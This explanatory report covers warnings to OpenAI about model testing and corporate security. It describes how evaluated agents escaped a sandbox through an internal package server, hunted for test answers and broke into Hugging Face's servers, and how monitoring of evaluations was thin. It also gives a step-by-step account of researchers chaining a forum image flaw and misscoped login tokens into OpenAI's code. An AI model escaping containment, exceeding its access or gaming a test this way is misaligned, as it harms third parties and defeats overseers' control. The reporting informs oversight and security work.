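# Security warnings to OpenAI about model testing and corporate infrastructure, and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

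## The July 2026 incident and the report of earlier warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI models that got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had emailed executives months earlier, before the break-in, to caution them about the testing, and that outside security researchers had found ways into the company's systems. The two researcher reports that the newspaper described in detail came after the break-in, on 25 July and in September, and concerned OpenAI's corporate systems and products rather than its tests.

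### The break-in at Hugging Face

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs evaluations, tests of what the model can do or tends to do, partly to decide what safeguards it needs. One of these is ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Its makers described it in a paper of 11 May 2026, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his weblog. To pass a task, a model has to exploit a vulnerability (a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do) and retrieve a hidden answer. The models took the test as agents, carrying out each task in many steps with software tools. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it ran them without the filters that stop dangerous hacking in its public products because it wanted to estimate the most they could do. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching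 other systems. Agents in the sandbox could install software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted internally. From 8 July, agents reached the internet through that server by exploiting a zero-day, a vulnerability that the server's maker did not yet know about.

Once outside, the agents looked for the answers to the test. They inferred that Hugging Face might host them, found login credentials that some of its users had left exposed online, and used these together with flaws in Hugging Face's software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. Its staff had worked through more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole operation,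 but they did not yet know which model powered it when Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and investigators found the link to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already available to customers, and a more capable research model that it later said it had never meant to release.

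Most of what the public knows about events inside OpenAI's network comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a separate report on how the models had behaved. No law required OpenAI to disclose anything about the events. Booth (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that recent laws in California and New York require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Because these rules are so loose, outsiders learn about a company's internal disputes mostly when staff talk to reporters.

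### What The New York Times reported

Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman wrote the report of 29 September. It appeared a day after OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns.

The report's central claim is that two employees emailed top executives months before the July incident to say they were worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to the report, executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and no additional security protocols followed.

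The evidence for these statements is uneven. The reporters saw the employees' messages themselves, but only the workers' own account supports the claim that nothing changed afterwards. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), as reprinted by Business Standard, gives no names or positions for the workers, who "were not authorized to speak publicly on sensitive matters", so readers cannot judge how much of OpenAI's security work they could see. The word "ignored" in the headline is also a little stronger than the story supports. The executives did reply, and the workers describe something closer to a refusal to slow down.

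Two other sources make it likely that the employees were warning about a real gap. On 24 July, two months before the newspaper's report, an anonymous OpenAI staffer told Booth that the company carefully monitored what agents did on Codex, its coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post of 26 August, supports this account. By then the company had built chain-of-thought monitoring, which automatically checks the reasoning a model writes down, and applied it to many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not to the evaluations in which the incident began. Neither source shows what executives knew when they received the emails. It is also uncertain whether the emails were about the same kind of test, because the employees wrote about the newest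 models and their release dates, while an internal research model with no planned release did most of the damage in July.

Beyond this exchange, the reporters alleged that OpenAI habitually put security second. *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), an account of their report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says employees told them that staff had raised concerns about testing for months and that the company each time either brushed them aside or moved too slowly. Employees also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, with little involvement from the chief executive, Sam Altman. The reporters attribute this division of responsibility to unnamed staff and cite no document for it.

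The researchers, by contrast, spoke under their own names. Mohan Pedhapati of the security company Hacktron and Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, each described a flaw that their team had found and reported. Between them, the researchers in the report said they had been able to view employees' internal communications and had found other flaws that would expose OpenAI's internal code and ChatGPT users' chat logs. They said OpenAI at first disregarded them. Their evidence for the flaws is stronger than the employees' evidence about testing, because OpenAI paid both teams a reward, which it is unlikely to have done if the flaws were not real. Their complaint about how the company treated them is harder to check, although the reporters saw some of the correspondence in Hacktron's case.

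The newspaper reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes from testing, but that OpenAI had more known cases. In about a dozen incidents, OpenAI's systems had broken into organisations or tried to, and the targets included websites of US government agencies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, told the reporters that the problem was in a sense particular to OpenAI, and blamed poor security and careless training. He added that the other companies were not much better. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had described some of the other companies' cases in August. A Meta model, told to hack a fictitious company inside a test, broke into a real company whose website used the same name, because a contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly given it internet access. Anthropic attributed three break-ins by its own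 models to the same error by Irregular.

According to 凤凰网, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company was committed to security and took every report or concern seriously. He said that staff could raise security problems through internal channels and that OpenAI acted immediately on vulnerabilities that independent researchers reported. He acknowledged that the company needed to move faster as its models became more capable, and said it had slowed some of its AI development and was changing its research and testing to make them more secure.

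This reply is general and does not rebut the specific charge. Having internal channels does not settle the matter, because the two employees had already reached top executives and received an answer. The statement about acting at once directly contradicts what the researchers said.

### Testing and corporate infrastructure

Short versions of the report tend to leave out half of it. Freedman's one-line announcement on X mentioned only employees who had raised alarms "months before the Hugging Face incident". Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduced the line and called for OpenAI's management to go. The line accurately summarises the emails, but the report presents the researchers as part of the same pattern, so a reader who applies that date to them as well could wrongly conclude that outsiders had also foreseen the July break-in.

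The report covers two subjects. The first is model testing, including whether OpenAI monitors its agents closely enough during an evaluation and whether the sandbox contains them. The danger is that a model OpenAI is running could cause harm beyond the company. The known warnings about this came from employees. The second subject is the security of corporate infrastructure and products, meaning the systems where staff talk and keep code, and customers' ChatGPT accounts, which an intruder might break into. Outside researchers wrote the detailed reports on this, and neither report described a way for a model under test to escape its sandbox.

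The division by source is only rough, because employees worried about infrastructure too. In messages seen by The New York Times, staff asked whether the software OpenAI used to manage its everyday security was itself vulnerable. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), published in November, cites five people familiar with the matter who said that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. These warnings came well before July 2026, but they were about spying and theft by outsiders, including foreign governments, who staff feared could get at the company's technology with relative ease. A different spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that OpenAI was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in its defences.

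According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters on 19 July, after the Hugging Face break-in. Weaknesses in corporate infrastructure also matter for model testing, because a weakness that would help a human intruder move around inside a company can help an agent do the same once it has left its sandbox. This is a reason to take both sets of warnings seriously, but it does not mean that the reported employee messages predicted what the agents did.

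### Three kinds of warning

"OpenAI was warned" can mean several things, and they differ in who knew what and in what the company could have done about it.

An employee warning is a concern that someone working at OpenAI raises with managers, executives or the board. It is usually a judgement about practice, such as that monitoring is too limited, and executives can agree with it and still decide that the release date matters more. In a researcher report, someone outside the company tells it about a security flaw they have found. Many such reports arrive through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities within a stated scope. Researcher reports normally include a demonstration that engineers can repeat, so people argue more often about how serious the flaw is, or whether the programme covers it, than about whether it exists.

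An internal signal is an alert, an outage or a staff observation inside OpenAI showing that models were misbehaving, whether or not anyone intended it as a warning or acted on it. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, which systematically probes a network for services that respond. According to the technical report, responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

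| When | What happened | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| From before late 2022 | Staff complain to leaders and the board about lax controls | Employee warning | Corporate infrastructure |
| Months before July 2026 | Two employees email executives about monitoring | Employee warning | Testing |
| Late May 2026 | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | Internal signal | Testing |
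| 27 June 2026 | A monitoring tool detects a port sweep | Internal signal | Testing |
| **11–13 July 2026** | **Agents break into Hugging Face** | | |
| 25 July 2026 | Hacktron reports a way into OpenAI's systems | Researcher report | Corporate infrastructure |
| September 2026 | Objective-See reports a flaw exposing ChatGPT conversations | Researcher report | Products |

Stuckey later apologised to Hacktron, according to 凤凰网, so OpenAI has shown some regret over a researcher's report. Its admission about warnings missed before the July incident covers only internal signals. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs" had contributed to the incident, and gave the observation from late May as its example. The post does not confirm the two employees' emails, which were first reported a month later.

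The late-May case may also fit more than one category. People at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw internet access that the rules did not allow, but the leaders who handled the Artifactory outage in early July did not know that the board existed or what it meant. If someone on the team that saw this activity had reported it to a manager, the case would count as an employee warning as well. OpenAI has not said whether anyone did.

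## What employees told executives about testing and security

### The two emails about monitoring

Two employees' emails to top executives are the best evidence that staff warned OpenAI about its testing before July. In Business Standard's reprint of the story, the sentence about their worry over monitoring also gives two aims, "to gauge the technology's sophistication and to secure the models", but does not make clear whether they were aims of the tests or of the monitoring. 凤凰网 took them to be aims of the monitoring, and wrote that without it OpenAI could neither judge how advanced the models were nor make sure they were secure.

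Monitoring does help with the first of these, because a test score alone doesn't show whether a model worked out the answers or found them. OpenAI can only tell by looking at what the model did. "Secure the models" is vaguer. It could mean keeping a model inside its sandbox or preventing its theft. The reported wording doesn't mention a model reaching the internet or attacking another company. Going by that wording, the employees had noticed a lack of oversight, but it would be too generous to say they predicted the Hugging Face incident.

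The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly. In the reported exchange, they did not dispute that the monitoring was inadequate, though they may have done so in parts that the reporters left out. The published accounts also leave out what, if anything, the two employees asked the company to do. If they only wanted someone to watch the tests, speed is an odd reason for refusing, since a monitor that records and flags what a model does can run alongside a test without slowing it much. Speed is a better reason if they wanted staff to review each run before the next one started, or wanted OpenAI to finish building its monitoring tools first.

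They also leave out how the reporters learned of the executives' answer. The reporters viewed the employees' messages, and may have read the reply there or heard about it from the workers. The workers said that no new security protocols followed. They would probably have noticed a rule that affected their own work, but they could have missed a change elsewhere in the company.

Neither the reprint nor 凤凰网's account quotes the emails or dates them more precisely than "months before" the models got out. The date matters because OpenAI's models changed quickly. If executives read the emails in January, they were deciding about older models than the ones that broke into Hugging Face, and ExploitGym had not yet been described publicly. By late spring, the models were closer to those of July, so executives would have had less excuse if they read the emails then. With the date, one could also work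 out which models were the "newest" at the time and whether OpenAI already had a monitoring system it could have switched on for evaluations.

In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). No published evidence places either of the two employees who sent the emails on that team, and they may have written before anyone had seen the board. Their complaint makes sense even if they didn't know about the board, because someone who knew how OpenAI ran its evaluations could see that monitoring was thin without catching an agent misbehaving.

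### Questions about security software

Two employees said staff had been voicing concerns about testing for months. They are probably the two who wrote the emails, although 凤凰网 does not identify them as such. If they are, their claim that the emails were part of a wider pattern does not independently corroborate the emails. "For months" is also imprecise because the two were speaking in September, and some of the concerns they had in mind may date from after the July incident, when many more people at OpenAI had reason to worry.

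Besides the emails, the newspaper saw messages in which staff asked about flaws in OpenAI's everyday security software. The question was sensible because such software often has wide access to a company's computers, which it needs to inspect them or change their settings, and an intruder who takes it over can gain the same access. But the published accounts do not name the software, and staff had not demonstrated a flaw. There is no reason to think they meant Artifactory, the package server through which agents reached the internet, since a package server distributes software to developers and is not usually a tool for managing security.

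The employees complained that OpenAI either brushed concerns aside or moved too slowly. Brushing a concern aside is different from moving slowly on an accepted problem, because the company may never find out whether there was a problem. Without the individual cases, it is impossible to tell which happened more often. The employees also expected more problems to come out, because OpenAI was still reviewing what new models had done during tests and hackers were still warning it about unfixed flaws.

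### Who made the decisions

Staff said that Brockman and Stuckey made everyday security decisions and that Altman was little involved. Much of this is ordinary, since such decisions are Stuckey's job as chief information security officer and chief executives often delegate everyday security. Brockman's role matters more because a president has to think about the whole company, including its release schedule, and so has to weigh security concerns against launch dates.

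The account does not identify who answered the two emails. Brockman or Stuckey may have done so, but a general description of who handled security is not evidence that either of them wrote the reply. Altman may also have known about the exchange, since delaying a test that a release depended on would have been a larger decision than most day-to-day ones, and other executives might well have taken it to him.

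The arrangement has since changed, at least in part. Two people told Reuters that by November Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had taken charge of an initiative to secure OpenAI's internal systems. One of them said that in August Sottiaux had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) has since reported a similar figure from OpenAI itself, which said that 25% of its product engineers had taken part in a drive to find and fix weaknesses. One account refers to production engineers and the other to product engineers, but they very likely describe the same effort, which is some reason to trust Reuters' sources on matters that OpenAI has not confirmed. Sottiaux had engineers to move, which a security chief often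 lacks, but he is also responsible for products that security work may delay.

### Complaints from before ChatGPT

Staff complaints about corporate security began before the emails and came from more people. Reuters reported on 3 November 2026, citing five sources, that some of the employees who approached top leaders and the board came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

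The employees' most specific complaint was about OpenAI's monorepo, a single shared repository that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, so an intruder who stole one employee's login could learn about far more than that employee's project. The code was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers, but its complexity no longer offers much protection because an AI agent can sift through that much material.

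The five people had a similar worry about research documentation, much of which OpenAI had kept on GitHub, a website for storing code, and Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI replied that it had restricted access to sensitive work, that it held much of its most sensitive material in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository did not contain the models' weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. Someone who steals the weights can run the model, while someone who reads the code and research notes learns how to build a similar one. Staff who worried about foreign governments were mostly concerned about theft of code and notes.

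Sources told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments in which it tested models, according to EconoTimes's summary of the report. Three of them traced the problem to changes that researchers made to internal testing tools without regular security checks. OpenAI replied that it now carries out such reviews periodically. A researcher might, for example, add a tool or open a connection to get a test running, and if nobody from security looks at the change, the sandbox could end up less isolated than its designers intended. This weakness is closer to what went wrong in July than anything else Reuters reported. But the sources described it to Reuters in the autumn, and the available accounts of the report do not establish that anyone had raised it with executives before the incident.

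OpenAI's replies mostly describe its current practices, and the sources were mostly describing past ones, so both may be right. OpenAI answered the complaint about missing reviews by saying that it does them now, which comes close to admitting that it once did not. The accounts of its reply give no date for the change.

Comparatively open research practices also help AI companies recruit people and encourage creative work, and new controls take up engineers' time, according to Reuters, as cited by EconoTimes. Researchers who can read one another's code can reuse it and find mistakes in it. The executives who heard these complaints were therefore weighing a possible theft against a certain slowdown. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, thought competition left them no choice. In a post on X quoted by AsiaOne, he wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security",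 even to protect themselves against their country's greatest adversaries. Unlike most of the staff critics, DePue used his own name, but he was writing about AI leaders in general and did not describe a particular warning.

### The recording device

Reuters' report stemmed from a criminal case. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room. On 13 October, the Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who was then an engineer at the company, on a charge of planting it. According to a court filing, Alfozan had also used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to identify the OpenAI officials most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. AsiaOne reported that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit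 him for a new AI venture. These are allegations, and Alfozan's lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery did not surprise them, though that is easy to say in hindsight. The case only partly supports their old complaints. If the filing is right, an engineer could use an ordinary staff tool to look up executives' travel and meetings, which fits the complaint that information circulated too widely inside OpenAI. But stricter limits on who could read code would not have stopped an employee from leaving a recorder in a meeting room, and Reuters did not show that any of the practices staff had criticised made the alleged spying possible.

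Widmann, the spokesperson, told Reuters that "the actions we've taken recently show that programme doing its job", referring to OpenAI's security programme. OpenAI did find the recorder, but Widmann did not address how long it had been there or what it had picked up, and how much credit OpenAI deserves depends on both.

### The 2023 intrusion and Aschenbrenner's memo

An earlier intrusion gives firmer support to the complaints about documentation, in which staff worried that an outsider could learn a good deal from what colleagues wrote to one another. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems in which OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, citing two people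 who knew about it and asked for anonymity. The Star in Malaysia ran the report as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

Executives told employees about the intrusion at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 but decided not to make it public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI or other law enforcement. They thought the culprit was a private person and knew of no link to any foreign state, so they did not treat the theft as a national security matter. The reporters did not explain the basis for this belief, which was convenient for the company and which law enforcement had no chance to test. Fortune (2024) also noted that OpenAI had told its staff about the breach but had not previously disclosed it publicly. The newspaper's story appeared about 15 months after the staff meeting.

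Some employees took the intrusion as a sign that China or another foreign adversary could steal OpenAI's technology too. One of them was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on keeping future AI systems from causing serious harm. After the breach, he sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. This is the best-attested employee warning about corporate security, because its author and recipient are known and OpenAI has acknowledged that Aschenbrenner raised concerns. The memo did not warn about testing, so it was not an early version of the two employees' emails.

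OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company fired him for leaking other information, and argued that the real motive was political. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the newspaper that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work. A month earlier, in June 2024, Aschenbrenner had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, according to the company, his memo to the board about security was a major reason for firing him. The Star's article contains no document that would settle which account is correct.

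The article also included no reply from the board to the memo. It described OpenAI's recently created Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency who had also joined the board. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the newspaper that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". Reuters' sources dated the first complaints to the same period. Both statements can be true, since a company can spend money on security and still leave its code open to most of its engineers.

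### Anonymity and hindsight

Apart from Aschenbrenner and DePue, almost everyone who has described these complaints from the inside has done so anonymously. The reporters know who their sources are and have presumably checked that they worked where they claimed to, but readers don't know whether a source ran evaluations or only heard about them, or whether the source had fallen out with a manager. Reuters described its five sources as people familiar with the matter, which could mean someone who complained to the board or someone who later heard about the complaint. The sources may also overlap, so the two employees in The New York Times, the five people in Reuters and the staffer who spoke to Booth in July could be fewer than eight people.

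Staff have good reasons to stay anonymous. On 1 October, two days after The New York Times published its story, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the three had violated its rules on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026). They have no known link to the two employees who sent the emails. OpenAI may have had proper grounds for the dismissals, but they would still make other employees more careful about talking to outsiders, so there may be warnings that the public has never heard of.

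But hindsight can make the warnings look more prescient than they were. The New York Times reported on the emails after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and a complaint is much more likely to reach a newspaper if events seem to bear it out. If staff had sent executives a hundred worried emails in the first half of 2026, on subjects from office doors to medical advice, a couple would have looked prescient by September almost regardless of what happened in July. To judge how seriously executives should have taken these two employees, one would want to know how many similar warnings the executives received and how many proved wrong, but nobody outside OpenAI has those numbers.

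This objection is weaker against the emails than it would be against a prediction. The employees were describing how OpenAI ran its tests at the time, including whether anyone monitored them, and executives could have checked their claims by asking the people who ran the tests. The employees could have been right about the gap in monitoring even if better monitoring would not have prevented the break-in.

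Hindsight is also less of a concern with Aschenbrenner's memo, which was publicly known two years before the Hugging Face incident. The former employees who told Reuters that the recorder did not surprise them were speaking after OpenAI had found it, so hindsight is a greater concern with their accounts.

### OpenAI's internal channels

In OpenAI's general response to the staff complaints, Pusateri told The New York Times that employees have internal channels for raising them. One channel, an anonymous hotline that OpenAI created for staff concerns, dates from at least 2024. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* mentioned it that year, when current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter about their freedom to raise concerns.

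A hotline helps employees who are afraid to speak, but the two who wrote the emails needed someone who would overrule a release schedule on their behalf. A reporting channel would have made a difference for them only if it had that power or led to someone who did. Pusateri's reply, as 凤凰网 reported it, did not cover who decides on a concern once an employee has raised it, or whether a concern had ever delayed a test before July. By late September, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers objected on safety grounds. The Hugging Face incident had happened by then, but not when executives answered the two emails.

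## How outside researchers reached OpenAI's internal code in July 2026

Staff had complained that an intruder with one employee's login could see far too much of OpenAI's code. On 25 July 2026, three outsiders obtained such logins by taking over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini work for Hacktron, a small security firm in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They used one of the accounts to propose a harmless change to the company's main code repository. They reported the problem to OpenAI the same day, and the company fixed it within hours.

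By then the agents' break-in at Hugging Face had been over for 12 days, and OpenAI had admitted responsibility. The researchers' firm, Hacktron AI, had already published an analysis, *here is how openai model hacked huggingface*, which described the incident as perhaps the most concerning event to come out of OpenAI. The incident probably did not prompt the researchers' work, since they wrote in September that they had started looking for vulnerabilities at leading AI companies a few months earlier.

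### From a forum login to source code

OpenAI's public help forum runs on software from a company called Discourse, which also hosts the forum on its own servers. Visitors can log in with their OpenAI accounts through single sign-on, which lets them use one login for several services. Some OpenAI employees had also logged in this way.

*Hacking OpenAI*, by three researchers writing as rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), describes two flaws. One was in libheif, free software that the forum used to read certain kinds of uploaded image. Its developers had corrected the faulty code the year before, but the forum's server still had an uncorrected version. The flaw let the researchers run their own commands on the server and gave them administrator control of the forum.

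On its own, this would have harmed the forum's members but been of little use to someone who wanted OpenAI's source code. The other flaw was that OpenAI had set up its single sign-on incorrectly. When someone logs in through single sign-on, the website typically receives a token, a string of characters that proves who the person is. A token for a help forum should work only on that forum. 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛* cites a Wall Street Journal report of 17 September that the tokens on the forum's server also worked on ChatGPT. Some of them belonged to OpenAI employees, so anyone who controlled the forum could use ChatGPT as those employees.

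The researchers had picked the forum because they suspected it might lead to other OpenAI services, but they were surprised that the tokens worked directly on ChatGPT.

The researchers did not need another flaw to get from ChatGPT to the code, because at least one of the employees had connected GitHub, where OpenAI keeps code. Users can connect ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to outside services such as email, Slack and GitHub. Whoever controlled that employee's account could ask Codex to read code or suggest changes to it, with whatever permissions the employee had. Such connections make an agent useful to programmers, but they also give anyone who steals a ChatGPT login access to much more than old conversations.

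The cybersecurity news site The Hacker News noted that OpenAI had not publicly described the login flaw by 19 September, so the explanation of how it worked comes from the researchers and newspaper reports. OpenAI confirmed to the researchers that it had fixed a flaw on its side and later paid them for finding it.

### The timeline of 25 July

The researchers began examining how the forum handled images on 23 July and reached OpenAI's code less than 72 hours later. Most of the important events happened that Saturday.

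| Time on 25 July (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | The researchers gain control of the forum's server |
| 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem through Bugcrowd, the website that handles OpenAI's bug bounty |
| 13:30–15:30 | They enter employees' accounts, open the change request, add this to their report and message friends at OpenAI |
| About 15:30 | They stop testing |
| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed the flaw |

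By the researchers' count, OpenAI addressed the flaw about 14 hours after their first report and a little over seven hours after they finished testing. That is quick for a weekend and for a flaw in a login system that many services share.

The order of events matters to the dispute that followed, because the researchers entered employees' accounts after sending OpenAI their first report. When they sent it, they had already confirmed that the problem affected more than the forum, so OpenAI had the basic facts. Their actions that afternoon showed how far an intruder could get.

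The researchers proved their access by opening a pull request, a proposed change to code that a project's other engineers can accept or reject. It would have added the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" (proof of concept) and links to their social media accounts to a documentation file. Nobody at OpenAI accepted it. This was a considerate way to prove access, because it left the code unchanged and OpenAI could find the request in its own records. The researchers showed they could propose a change to OpenAI's code, but not that they could make one. A malicious intruder might have disguised a harmful change as an employee's routine work, and nobody knows whether a reviewer would have noticed.

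How much of the code the researchers read is less clear. They wrote that they used the pull request to prove their access without learning anything sensitive. According to 张, they also read files in the repository through ChatGPT and stopped when they realised they might come across sensitive data. OpenAI said its review of GitHub had found only limited reading of code changes and repository metadata. These accounts can all be true if the files they opened were unimportant, but "limited" is vague, and OpenAI did not say how many files were read.

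The researchers also reported the image flaw to Discourse on 25 July. Discourse told The Wall Street Journal that it had fixed the flaw that day. According to the researchers' timeline, Discourse replied on 26 July, had a fix ready on 27 July and published advice for its users on 28 July. The earlier date may refer to the forums that Discourse hosts, and the later ones to the software that other organisations install themselves.

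### What Claude contributed

The researchers did much of the technical work with AI models from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. On 23 July they gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the forum software and asked it to check libheif for security problems. It found that some fixes were missing. Although they were using a version of the model that Anthropic offers to qualified security professionals, its first attempt to write code to exploit the flaw failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had found an approach that worked.

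The newer model may well have made the difference, but this is a single case. Opus 5 could build on what Opus 4.8 had already found, and the researchers had another day to think about the problem. Nobody has reported running Opus 4.8 for the same length of time to see whether it would also have succeeded.

In *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, Kanchwala put the cost of using the AI models at under $3,000, which leaves out the time of three skilled people. Pedhapati told The Wall Street Journal that they were just three ordinary people with subscriptions to Claude and Codex, but that understates their experience. Their firm had previously published work on vulnerabilities at other technology companies, including Supabase and PostHog. They had looked at Discourse before and knew that its main program was hard to attack, so they went after one of the components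 it relied on. They also guessed, before they had any access, that the forum might be a way into OpenAI's other services. Someone without their experience could have paid for the same models and never thought to look at a help forum.

Still, the models probably saved them much specialised work. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, read Hacktron's report and told The Wall Street Journal that until last year only a few thousand people had the skill to find flaws of this kind. He said AI agents are now spreading that ability to people with less training. Anthropic's vetting of security professionals may not hold criminals back for long. The security company ThreatDown found criminals on online forums selling access to accounts similar to the one the researchers used, for as little as $800.

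### The dispute over OpenAI's response

When Hacktron published its post on 13 September, the researchers said they appreciated OpenAI's "attention to detail and fast resolution of this issue". Five days later, CBS News also described OpenAI's response as prompt in *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*.

The New York Times gave a less friendly account on 29 September. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI at first questioned the researchers' methods. Stuckey, its security chief, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was sad or pathetic (the Chinese translation could mean either) that they had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the company's weaknesses. Pedhapati said the team felt that OpenAI was angry with them. Stuckey later apologised, and Pusateri, the company's spokesman, thanked the researchers for getting in touch and sharing their findings.

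The two versions can be reconciled because OpenAI's is mostly about how fast its engineers worked, while the newspaper's is about how a senior executive spoke of the people who had reported the flaw. Hacktron's own timeline shows a same-day fix, so Pusateri's statement that the company acts immediately on vulnerabilities reported by outsiders is accurate in this case. The newspaper's broader claim that OpenAI initially disregarded researchers does not fit well with that timeline. The newspaper has the better evidence on the executive's tone, since its reporters saw the message and Stuckey apologised for how OpenAI had behaved.

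Hacktron had reasons to leave the quarrel out of its post. It sells security services to technology companies, and a public argument with one as well known as OpenAI would not have helped its business. It had also discussed at least some of the post's contents with OpenAI, and removed a link to the pull request at the company's request. The researchers' praise may be sincere, but it isn't a full account of their dealings with OpenAI.

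凤凰网 did not date Stuckey's message. If Stuckey wrote it in late July, the security team was still dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, which makes the irritation at learning that strangers were inside employees' accounts easier to understand. Irritation was still a poor response to people who had found a serious flaw and reported it within hours, because other researchers who hear of it may decide that reporting to OpenAI isn't worth the trouble.

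OpenAI's bug bounty explicitly excluded testing of the Discourse-hosted forum, which was a much better objection than the one in Stuckey's message. OpenAI raised it when it paid the researchers $6,500 on 1 September, writing that the payment "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". The exclusion makes sense because the forum's servers belong to Discourse, and OpenAI cannot give strangers permission to break into another company's computers. Researchers who test outside a programme's scope also usually lose the legal protection it offers.

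The researchers might also have proved the login flaw less intrusively. Once they controlled the forum, they could in principle have logged in to it with their own account and checked whether that account's token worked on ChatGPT. They had already told OpenAI about the flaw when they entered employees' accounts, so entering them seems to have been unnecessary for getting it fixed.

The researchers also have a case. Companies often judge how serious a flaw is by what someone has done with it, and a report that a forum token works on ChatGPT sounds much less alarming than a pull request in the company's main repository. Criminals would have ignored the exclusion. A rule that puts every externally hosted service out of bounds also discourages researchers from looking at the places where those services connect to OpenAI's own login system, which is where this flaw was. OpenAI paid for the login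 flaw but disowned the way the researchers had reached it, which was a reasonable compromise, though it could not have had the finding without the method.

Hacktron's award was more than twice what the researchers had spent on AI models, but small for a route into OpenAI's code. Pogorelec (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, that OpenAI had since raised its top reward for exceptional critical findings to $172,000. Hacktron received less than 4% of that, though the comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI because the new maximum did not apply in September and OpenAI was paying for only one of the two flaws.

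### What the break-in proved

The break-in proved that on 25 July someone could get from a public help forum to OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI then closed the route. Both facts are better supported than most claims about the company's security, because OpenAI confirmed the fix, paid for the finding and had the pull request in its own records.

It also makes the old staff complaint about the monorepo harder to dismiss. 张 cited people familiar with the repository who said it contains the closely guarded algorithms that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient, but not the models' weights. OpenAI later told Reuters the same about the weights.

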